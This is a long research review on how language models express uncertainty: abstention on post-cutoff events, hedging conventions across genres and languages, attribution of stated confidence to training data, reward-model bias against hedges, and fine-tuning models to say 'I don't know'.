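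The scores for later events show that the models rarely knew anything about them, but not how they replied. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on 287,860 examples gave correct information about roughly 7 of 1,168 later events, and the rest of its replies scored zero. Gemini's instructions for the relaxed score assign zero to replies that are vague, wrong or invented, or that only repeat the question, and they have no category for admitting ignorance. A model that answered "No, I have never heard of it" every time would therefore get the same leakage score as one that invented a history for every event. This is unfortunate because the question makes "no" a natural reply, unlike many of the prompts in the Classical Chinese study.

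### A benchmark that includes abstention

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring abstention. Its benchmark has 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. In 62 of them, the correct response is to abstain, because nobody writing at the stated date could have known the answer. For example, one question concerns the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a radio textbook published in 1924, but such antennas did not exist until the 1940s. The prompt tells models to reply "insufficient information" in these cases, so they only have to recognise when the phrase applies.

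Underwood and colleagues combine these 62 questions with 172 others on knowledge and inference into a single score. When the models wrote their own answers, Talkie scored 20.3% as a base model and 22.6% after tuning. A program that always replied "insufficient information" would score about 26%. If every question counts equally, the base model must have failed at least 14 of the abstention questions and the tuned model at least 9, and both could have failed many more.

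OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, so by the same reasoning it passed at least 52 of the 62. But a modern model has been trained on plenty of text about ferrite rod antennas, so to pass it has to work out that a writer in 1924 could not have known about them. That takes historical knowledge and is almost the opposite of recognising its own ignorance. For Talkie the same question tests real ignorance, so a separate abstention score for Talkie is the more useful figure here.

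### Replies about later events

The published replies contain confident inventions, even where some information had leaked and the model had part of the answer. TypewriterLM stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic on 27 November 1918. The year is right, but the day and month are wrong and don't match the leaked yearbook, which gives 18 October. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie correctly named Roosevelt, then listed laws he had signed and dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though both became law in 1933. Neither reply contains a hedge.

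Talkie could still produce an explanation where no later information had leaked into its training data. In a conversation that a user posted online, it described digital computers as people who calculate "by means of the fingers alone" and work in private houses. "Computer" was a job title in 1930, so the model had an existing meaning to draw on. In another posted exchange, Talkie was asked what the world would look like in 2025. It gave a population of 6.6 billion and credited the forecast to an unnamed "eminent statistician".

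These examples cannot show how often the models make up answers. Luo and colleagues and Levine and colleagues printed replies that illustrate leakage, so they left out admissions of ignorance. Users tend to share replies that amuse them, and few people would bother to post "I have not heard of it".

### How the models learned to reply

An admission of ignorance would also mean different things in different models, because their developers tuned them on different material. To keep modern language out of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built each reply in its tuning data from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A language model then wrote a question or request to fit the reply. If TypewriterLM said it had never heard of an event, it would be unlikely to have copied the phrase from a modern chatbot.

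However, this method may also discourage admissions of ignorance. Because each reply came before its question, almost every question in the tuning data has an answer. A reply could admit ignorance only if the original passage did. A few passages may have, since 15 of the example dialogues come from parliamentary debates, in which ministers sometimes say that they have no information. Tuning examples can determine how a model replies to unfamiliar questions in general, so TypewriterLM may have learned to answer everything. If so, its invented answers would be weak evidence of what base training produces.

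Talkie's post-training began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Levine and colleagues then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies, and trained the model further on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably made Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version answered in the numbered-list style of web articles. Talkie could also have picked up a modern assistant's way of saying it is unfamiliar with something. The risk is greater for GPT-1900, which, according to Luo and colleagues, learned from replies that a modern language model wrote freely.

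### The missing measurement

Researchers could complete the test by asking these models the HISTORY-EVENT questions again and counting admissions of ignorance separately from invented answers. For the TypewriterLM version tuned on 287,860 examples, the relaxed scores imply that it knew something about roughly 117 of the 576 events before its cutoff and showed no knowledge of the other 459. The internal-state account predicts a higher rate of admissions among the 459, even when comparing events from the same decade and of similar fame. The groups are large enough that a difference between 4% and 12%, for example, would be more than three times its standard error.

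HISTORY-EVENT allows researchers to measure surprise and replies on the same events, which the Classical Chinese study did not do. They could check whether admissions of ignorance become more frequent as surprise rises among events of the same period. Comparing earlier events with later ones would be less informative, because later events also differ in vocabulary and topic.

A pair of models with different cutoffs would allow a stricter comparison. *TypeWriter 7.2B 1938 GGUF*, a model card by croqaz, lists a later instruction-tuned TypewriterLM whose name indicates a cutoff of 1938. Researchers could ask both models about the discovery of Tutankhamun's tomb in 1922, which should be covered in the 1938 model's training data but not in the 1913 model's. If the 1913 model answered "I don't know" more often across many such questions, the wording and topics of the questions could not explain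 the difference. Both models would need the same tuning for this comparison to work.

The same comparison is possible without tuning. talkie-lm's collection *talkie 13b* includes Talkie's base version and a base model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. Researchers could begin each prompt with sample exchanges that include admissions of ignorance, then ask both models about events after 1930. Web writers may admit ignorance more or less readily than writers before 1931, so the researchers would also need to ask about earlier events to measure how often each model usually admits ignorance.

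## How hedging varies by genre and language in chat models

People hedge for reasons besides doubt. According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers hedge more when they address someone of higher rank, such as a manager or teacher, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Hedging also protects the speaker, because confident people lose more credibility when they are wrong. Listeners allow for these motives. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two were equally common. They presumably assumed that the speaker was softening bad news.

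A model that copied human hedging perfectly would hedge according to the setting as well as uncertainty. Researchers can test for this in chat models by asking the same question in many settings and languages.

### Counts from four kinds of writing

Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers from arXiv and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. They counted percentages and a long list of confidence phrases, including both hedges and strengtheners such as "definitely" and "without a doubt". The mix of phrases differed between the four kinds of text. The figure 100 appeared exceptionally often in news articles, frequently in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. The figure 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

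The list of phrases is very broad. It counts "will", "fact" and "evidence" as strengtheners and "could" as a hedge, so a report that a minister will visit Paris counts as confident, and a line in a novel saying that someone could swim counts as doubtful. Some of the variation between genres may therefore reflect what people write about rather than how sure they are.

To compare these texts with chat models, the researchers put 100 exam questions from each of several subjects to six commercial models. They then measured whether the phrases that were common in each kind of text were also common in the models' replies, using Kendall's τ:

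$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two phrases are in the same order if the one more common in the texts is also more common in the replies. For confidence phrases, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53, which means that, if there are no ties, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs were in the same order. For percentages, τ ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. The low values may be partly due to gaps in the data, since 79% of whole-number percentages never appear in the Gutenberg books.

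These correlations are only weak evidence for the convention account. "Might" is more common than "purportedly" in almost any English text, so a model that hedged purely from its own uncertainty would also produce a positive τ. Ulmer and colleagues also could not confirm that the models had learned from these texts. The evidence would be stronger if a model's hedges resembled those in scientific papers when it discussed science and those on Reddit when it chatted.

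Post-training may also affect how much models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues found more strengtheners than hedges in three of four public collections of example dialogues, and people who rate models' answers tend to score hedged ones lower. Yet chat models can also hedge more than people do. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 150 argumentative essays by people with 75 by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study separates hedges that point to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds doubtful but points to no evidence. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' essays. However, the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so they may only have been following instructions.

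### The same questions in different company

A second experiment by Ulmer and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the setting affects how models hedge. They asked the six models the same 250 trivia questions in nine settings. In one, the model played an employee answering a boss, and in another, a citizen at an audience with a monarch. They instructed the model to choose between stating a percentage, using a confidence phrase and doing neither.

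In the neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence with a percentage or a phrase, or not at all. When they addressed a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often using both forms despite the instruction to pick one. The models had no less information about the answers when a monarch asked, so the setting must account for much of the change. They likely learned this from people's habit of hedging more towards their superiors.

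A model's own uncertainty might still determine which answers it hedges. As a partial check, Ulmer and colleagues compared the phrases with whether the answers were right. Their measure was Yule's Y:

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for answers with a hedge. If a model strengthens 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedges 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, Y is 0.6. A value of 0 means the phrases carry no information about correctness.

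The results ranged from perfect use of the phrases to the reverse of what a reader would want, depending on the model and the setting. Small numbers of hedged answers can easily produce such extremes. If a model hedged only two answers, both of them right, and strengthened at least one wrong answer, Y would be −1 however well it had done otherwise. The wide range is therefore weaker evidence of erratic hedging than it appears, but it gives no sign that the models reliably hedged wrong answers rather than right ones.

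### Five languages

Conventions also differ between languages. Linguists have found that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", that Japanese speakers hedge by default, and that German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether chat models reproduce these differences.

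GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in all five languages. Each prompt began with ten example answers, five certain and five uncertain, worded with phrases that speakers of the language had supplied. Other speakers then rated the certainty that GPT-4o's phrases conveyed as weak, moderate or strong. Weak phrases are called hedges and strong ones strengtheners.

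| Language | GPT-4o's accuracy | Replies with a confidence phrase | Strength of those phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 29.2% | 42% strong, 96% moderate or strong |
| French | 76.3% | 88.8% | 91% moderate or strong |
| German | 77.8% | 54.8% | 53% strong |
| Japanese | 77.1% | 76.7% | 59% weak |
| Mandarin | 75.8% | 23.4% | 80% strong |

Most of GPT-4o's phrases were weak in Japanese and strong in German, but its accuracy was almost the same in both languages, so its knowledge cannot easily explain the difference. The convention account predicts this difference if the model learned each language's habits from text in that language. The prompts may also have contributed, because their example phrases came from speakers who share those habits.

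The percentages also exclude replies without a confidence phrase, which made up most of the replies in English and Mandarin. When all replies are counted, strong phrases appeared in roughly 29% of replies in German, 19% in Mandarin (down from 80%) and 12% in English, which puts German above Mandarin.

Among GPT-4o's most frequent phrases, raters classified the Japanese for "I think it is X" (Xだと思う) as weak but its French and German equivalents as moderate. Some of the 59% therefore depends on how they classified a very common way to end a Japanese sentence.

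Japanese readers may not take hedges as a sign of much doubt. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language pair and showed them hard geography questions with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". Participants chose between using the AI's answer and looking it up later. Japanese-English bilinguals relied on the AI more often when the phrase was in Japanese, whether it was weak, moderate or strong. We would expect this if Japanese hedges are often a matter of courtesy and readers discount them.

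Within each language, GPT-4o's answers were somewhat more likely to be right when they contained a strong phrase. In English, 11% of the answers with a strong phrase were wrong, compared with 19% of all its answers, and in Japanese the figures were 15% and 23%. Rathi and colleagues describe the advantage over weaker phrases as slight. In German, the smaller Llama model was about as error-prone with strong phrases as it was overall, with 76.8% of the answers containing them wrong, compared with 77.0% of all its answers.

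### Language or register

GPT-4o hedges often in Japanese, but Chen and colleagues found that the rinna base models hedged in fewer than 1% of their Japanese answers, so language alone does not determine how often a model hedges. Register, the style of language that suits an occasion, is a more likely explanation. The rinna models learned partly from encyclopedia articles, which state facts flatly, while people answering a question in Japanese are expected to soften the reply. The monarch experiment also shows that a change of company can alter hedging when the questions stay the same.

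However, the two Japanese results measure different things. The 59% is a share of the confidence phrases GPT-4o produced when every example in its prompt contained one. The rinna figure is a share of all answers, from prompts that did not ask for a hedge. It also comes from a keyword search instead of human ratings. GPT-4o is also far larger and has had post-training. To separate register from language, researchers could give one Japanese model the same questions as an encyclopedia entry to complete and as a polite conversation.

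### How native speakers interpret the hedges

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the range of probabilities that readers attach to each phrase, whereas the earlier comparisons sorted phrases into a few levels of strength. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages. About two-thirds of the English answers contained a term from the linguist Ken Hyland's 1998 list of hedges. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer.

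Their ranges were wide, averaging 22 to 29 percentage points depending on the language. Japanese speakers gave lower values than others to phrases meant to convey high confidence, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases meant to convey very low confidence. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so these differences may come from its wording as well as from the readers.

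Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They estimated each model's confidence in four ways:

- the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer
- how often it chose the same answer in ten attempts
- the probability that native speakers would attach to its hedge, estimated from the ratings
- the percentage it stated when asked.

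The letter probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by repeated answers, hedges and stated percentages. Some hedges and percentages implied a confidence below 25%, although a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. The models thus had better information about their accuracy than they expressed in words.

Writing a hedge also seems to have made the letter probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 when the models only answered, but 0.28 when they also hedged. A smaller test without answer options gave a different ranking, with an error of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer, so neither was well calibrated.

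Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of letter probabilities and repeated answers, but it consistently improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. This suggests that post-training can make the confidence a model expresses match its accuracy more closely.

The models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference between English and French was not statistically significant. A difference between languages remained after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The gap appeared across the methods, so it probably does not come only from the models' choice of words.

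### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning for the model

All these comparisons interpret hedges as people would. A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual way but still use it consistently, for example only when its own confidence was about 80%. Liu and Cohan, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility. They defined *marker internal confidence* (MIC) as a model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses a particular hedge:

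$$\text{MIC}_{E,M,D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E \in s} \text{conf}_M(s)$$

$E$ is the hedge, $M$ is the model, $D$ is the dataset and $S$ is the number of sentences that contain the hedge. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan asked it the same question 20 more times and had another model judge how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. This measures *sampling spread*, or how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

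Suppose a model writes "likely" in three sentences, and 2, 8 and 5 of the 20 new answers contradict them, respectively. The confidences are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, so the MIC of "likely" is 0.75. One weakness of the method is that a model counts as fully confident if it repeats the same made-up claim every time.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets. Within a dataset, a hedge's average was a fairly good guide to new sentences, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied one dataset's averages to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

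The results for Qwen3-32B show why the averages transfer poorly. PopQA and SimpleQA contain many obscure facts, HaluEval tests whether models can spot invented answers, and SciQ consists of science exam questions.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
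| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" accompanied much higher confidence on SciQ than "probably" did on PopQA. The order of the hedges also varied, with "might" averaging higher confidence than "probably" on SimpleQA. On most datasets the hedges had similar averages, but "probably" and "possibly" were far apart on HaluEval. Across all 13 models, the standard deviation of the averages within a dataset was only 8% to 29% of their mean.

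The stability within a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems, because on an easy dataset, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost any hedge will have an average near 1 and predict new sentences well. A better test would measure how much the hedge improves on a prediction that uses only the dataset's overall average.

The prompt may also have made the hedging more uniform. It told models to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" and to provide only the hedged answer, so even a model with no uncertainty had a reason to hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although none of its 20 further answers disagreed.

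### The ranking of hedges

Models could still keep a rough order, with "probably" above "possibly" on most tasks, even if the values shift. Liu and Cohan measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two datasets give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, which seems to support a stable scale.

But the ranking treated sentences with no hedge as one more marker. When Liu and Cohan left them out, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. It dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. The average across all 13 fell from 0.73 to 0.39. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so some models may have a real scale of hedges.

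One item can have this much influence because each ranking is short. If the rankings of four hedges in two datasets have a correlation of 0, adding unhedged sentences at the top of both raises it to 0.5, even though the order of the hedges is no more consistent than before.

If models were consistently more confident in unhedged sentences, whether they hedged would still indicate their confidence, even if their choice of hedge did not. Qwen3-32B fits this pattern on SciQ, with an average confidence of 0.99 for unhedged sentences and 0.96 for those with "likely". GPT-5 shows the reverse on the same dataset, with 0.74 for unhedged sentences and 0.81 for "likely". A stable ranking therefore does not guarantee that a model is more confident when it doesn't hedge.

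For several models, the confidence attached to a hedge was also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. Task difficulty therefore explains part of what a hedge appears to mean. The rare-topic confound could have a similar effect within a dataset if models tend to use "possibly" for obscure people and "probably" for famous ones.

Liu and Cohan also told four of the models that they had "high metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent awareness of their own confidence. Earlier work had found that such prompts make a model's hedges, as people interpret them, match its confidence more closely. But in all four models, the average sampling spreads for different hedges moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of these averages fell from 29% of their mean to 13%, so its sampling spread was even harder to infer from its choice of hedge.

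## Tracing stated confidence back to training data

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) searched the training data for texts that influence how confident a model says it is, whereas comparisons between genres and languages infer the source of a model's hedges from its output. Their method, TracVC, requires public training data, so they mostly tested the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. They conclude that the largest of these may imitate the language of certainty instead of relying on what it learned about the question, but their measure hardly depends on the confidence the model states.

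### How TracVC works

The model first answers a question. In response to a second prompt, it states a probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.

A search engine then retrieves two sets of ten training texts. The "content" texts share words with the question and answer, while the "confidence" texts share words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", a content text might discuss Foxy Brown, while a confidence text might contain the word "probability" but have nothing to do with the question.

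TracVC estimates each text's influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would alter that loss fastest. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the other more predictable. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{g(d)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert g(d)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

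Here $d$ is the training text, $x$ is the whole exchange (question, answer, request and stated number) and $g$ is the gradient. Xia and colleagues compute gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model.

Finally, TracVC compares every content text with every confidence text and counts which has the higher score:

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content text scores higher}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence text scores higher}}$$

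Suppose each set had only three texts, with content scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05 and confidence scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. The content text would score higher in five of the nine pairs and the confidence text in four, so the content-over-confidence ratio (ccr) would be 1.25. With ten texts in each set, each question gives 100 pairs, and the method adds up the two counts across all questions before dividing.

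### The ratios

The models answered 4,817 questions from five collections. The table gives the ratio for each model over all of them.

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both | Both, without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Ignoring ties, a ratio of 0.78 means content texts scored higher in 44% of pairs, and a ratio of 1.42 means they did in 59%. In every model, then, each kind of text scored higher in a substantial share of pairs.

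The ratio did not improve with model size. Xia and colleagues suggest that a larger model's extra capacity makes it more sensitive to superficial patterns. But only one of the three models has 13 billion parameters, so its low ratio could be due to something particular to its training rather than its size.

The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how one summarises the scores. For more than half of the questions, the most influential text was a confidence text from the pretraining search, but the ten content texts had higher average scores than the ten confidence texts.

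For OLMo2-13B, but not the smaller OLMo models, the ratio was higher on questions the model answered correctly. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model with the right answer may be drawing on training texts close to the question. The search could also produce the difference. It looks for texts that match the model's answer, so a wrong answer directs part of the search to the wrong subject.

### Whether the ratio explains the stated number

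Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the stated number and obtained nearly the same ratios, as the last column shows. They regard this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the ratio has little to do with why a model outputs a confidence of 0.9 rather than 0.4. The loss covers the whole exchange, and the number is only a few tokens of it, so the score mostly measures what helps the model predict the question, answer and request.

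Shared words affect both the search and the influence score. The search engine ranks texts by the words they share with the exchange. The score uses gradients of input embeddings, and *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes it a sum over tokens that occur in both texts. Context still matters because the gradients pass through the model's higher layers, but a text that expresses the same idea in different words will contribute little. The request for a probability is 21 words long, while "What genre is Foxy Brown?" has five, so confidence texts may have more words to match. This could lower the ratio for every model, but it would not easily explain why the OLMo 2 models differ.

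Much of the search also covered the wrong corpus. Xia and colleagues searched for pretraining texts in an existing index of Dolma v1.7. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's main pretraining mix came from a different web collection, DCLM-Baseline. Many of the texts that TracVC scored may therefore never have been in OLMo 2's training data, though the two collections could share some pages. The post-training search used each model's own data, and its ratios for the two OLMo 2 models differ even more, at 0.80 and 1.72.

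Gradient similarity is also an uncertain guide to influence. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that related methods performed poorly across several tasks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods by training small models with and without the texts that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The methods usually gave the left-out texts higher scores on average. Plain gradient similarity, the closest of the three to TracVC, consistently performed worst. Even with a better method, only 19% of the ten texts ranked most influential for a fact in Wikipedia mentioned both of its entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

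Researchers could test TracVC's conclusion directly with a similar experiment, by removing the confidence texts, retraining the model and checking whether its stated probabilities change.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not distinguish the convention account from the internal-state account. A model that based its number on internal uncertainty would still have to learn that people express probabilities between 0 and 1, and it could learn this from generic texts about confidence. Those texts might then strongly influence every reply without determining which number the model gives. The model in the experiment also has to give a probability every time, so it can never abstain. A model could learn to state numbers from one kind of text and to say "I don't know" from another.

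### How human ratings discourage hedging

During post-training, models can also learn conventions for expressing confidence. Developers often ask raters to choose the better of two answers, then train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chat model may learn to leave them out even when it is uncertain.

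Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that training on human ratings discouraged hedging in models from 2023 and earlier. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while versions trained on human ratings did the reverse. The researchers also had an open reward model score answer openings, such as "I think it's", to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, openings with a strengthener 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86.

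The human preferences behind that reward model were much weaker. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Some of the difference may reflect quality. Elsewhere in the study, only 32% of chat models' hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of those with a strengthener, so raters who cared only about correctness would tend to reject hedged answers more often.

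Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One Bias After Another* by keeping the answers the same and adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. They tested five reward models on four sets of questions. A reward model should score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, even if it reasonably scores a direct correct answer higher still. But when the correct answer was hedged, the models ranked it above a wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading reward model, scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one 73% of the time.

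The bias persists in newer reward models. The one newer model that Zhou and colleagues tested had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 for the other four models. But it also performed at chance on unhedged mathematics answers, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct wording. Before the change, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but only 34% when it had ranked the wrong answer higher. Its scores contained some information about which answers deserved a hedge, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

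The same bias affects numerical confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models preferred the high scores, whether the answer was good or bad. In two pairs of models, the version trained on human preferences mostly stated high confidence, while its predecessor used a wider range. The reward-model test explains inflated numbers more directly than TracVC does, because it changes the confidence score while keeping the answer the same.

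The direction of the bias depends on the training examples. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model whose preference for one answer over another had a correlation of only 0.07 with how much more that answer hedged. The correlation rose to 0.26 after the model was trained on examples in which the preferred answers hedged more.

Some developers also penalise hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond a permitted number. This is meant to stop a model from hedging every claim to avoid penalties for false ones. Such a rule can prevent empty hedges, but it counts words such as "possibly" and "seems" regardless of whether the model was uncertain.

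### Chatbot replies in web text

Base models can also learn an assistant's habits before any post-training, because the web now contains many chatbot replies. Researchers counted expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "as a large language model" and "delve", in *FineWeb*, a collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024. Their combined frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. People use some of these expressions too, so the count only roughly indicates how much text chatbots wrote.

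Stock refusals would be particularly easy to learn. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more.

The September 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. On average they refused 48%, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The models refused mainly on policy grounds, so the results do not show whether a base model abstains when it lacks an answer.

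Chatbot text cannot be the only source of these refusals. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the two newer models often sounded like chat models. LLaMA 1 also tended to say that it did not understand the request or was unable to help. One of the researchers suggested that it had learned this from the web, where people commonly turn down requests by saying "I don't know how to." If so, a model can copy claims of ignorance that people use as excuses, much as the Classical Chinese model may have copied claims that people made out of courtesy.

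A follow-up comment describes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public collection of text. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. As in the monarch experiment, only the setting had changed, which fits the convention account, at least for policy refusals.

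The source of such replies is harder to identify in newer base models because developers themselves now add dialogues and instructions to the pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of language model training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that synthetic instruction data made up 5% of the tokens in the last part of the base model's training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant refuses and explains why. A refusal from a model trained on such data could come from material its developers chose, from chatbot text on the web or from older human writing.

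Hugging Face's researchers trained 192 small models, two for each crawl of the web, to compare the quality of web text over time. These models could also help separate the last two sources. Researchers could ask them factual questions and count how often the answer is "I don't know". If chatbot text is responsible, the rate should rise in models trained on crawls from after early 2023. Researchers would also need to check whether the increase was larger on questions that each model could not answer.

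## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

Researchers can't easily trace a model's "I don't know" back through trillions of tokens of training text. They can, however, fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, and see how its behavior changes depending on which examples contain the phrase. Early work showed that models make fewer false claims after training on examples that abstain on difficult questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation and tested it by placing the same number of abstentions in randomly chosen examples.

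### The fallback reply

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks where a minor painter was born, and the model has never read about the painter. Training pushes it towards the right town, but nothing it has learned connects the name with the place. It can still lower its loss by learning what replies to such questions usually look like. In simplified notation, Kang and colleagues define the best reply of this kind as

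$$G = \underset{P}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,\,s)\,\in\,U} L(P, s)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x$ is a question, $s$ is its target reply (or a rule for scoring replies) and $L$ is the loss. $P$ is any set of probabilities for the possible replies, and $G$ is the $P$ with the lowest total loss. $G$ does not depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess". They hypothesize that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

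If the examples give target replies, the blind guess is the mix of replies in the unfamiliar examples. A model should therefore name a plausible town if its unfamiliar examples all name towns, and abstain if they all read "I don't know".

Fine-tuning can teach a model to give almost any fallback reply to unfamiliar questions, and the reply need not express ignorance as "I don't know" does. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. For one version of the model, the target letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

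### Matched labels and random labels

Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 12 times and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model, which differed only in the target replies.

| Target replies | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
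|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" replies, placed at random | No change in how often it abstained |

The wrong answers in the first row are partly a matter of definition, since a question counts as unfamiliar if the original model usually got it wrong. It is more informative that this version kept answering, as Schulman had predicted with the "Solo" example.

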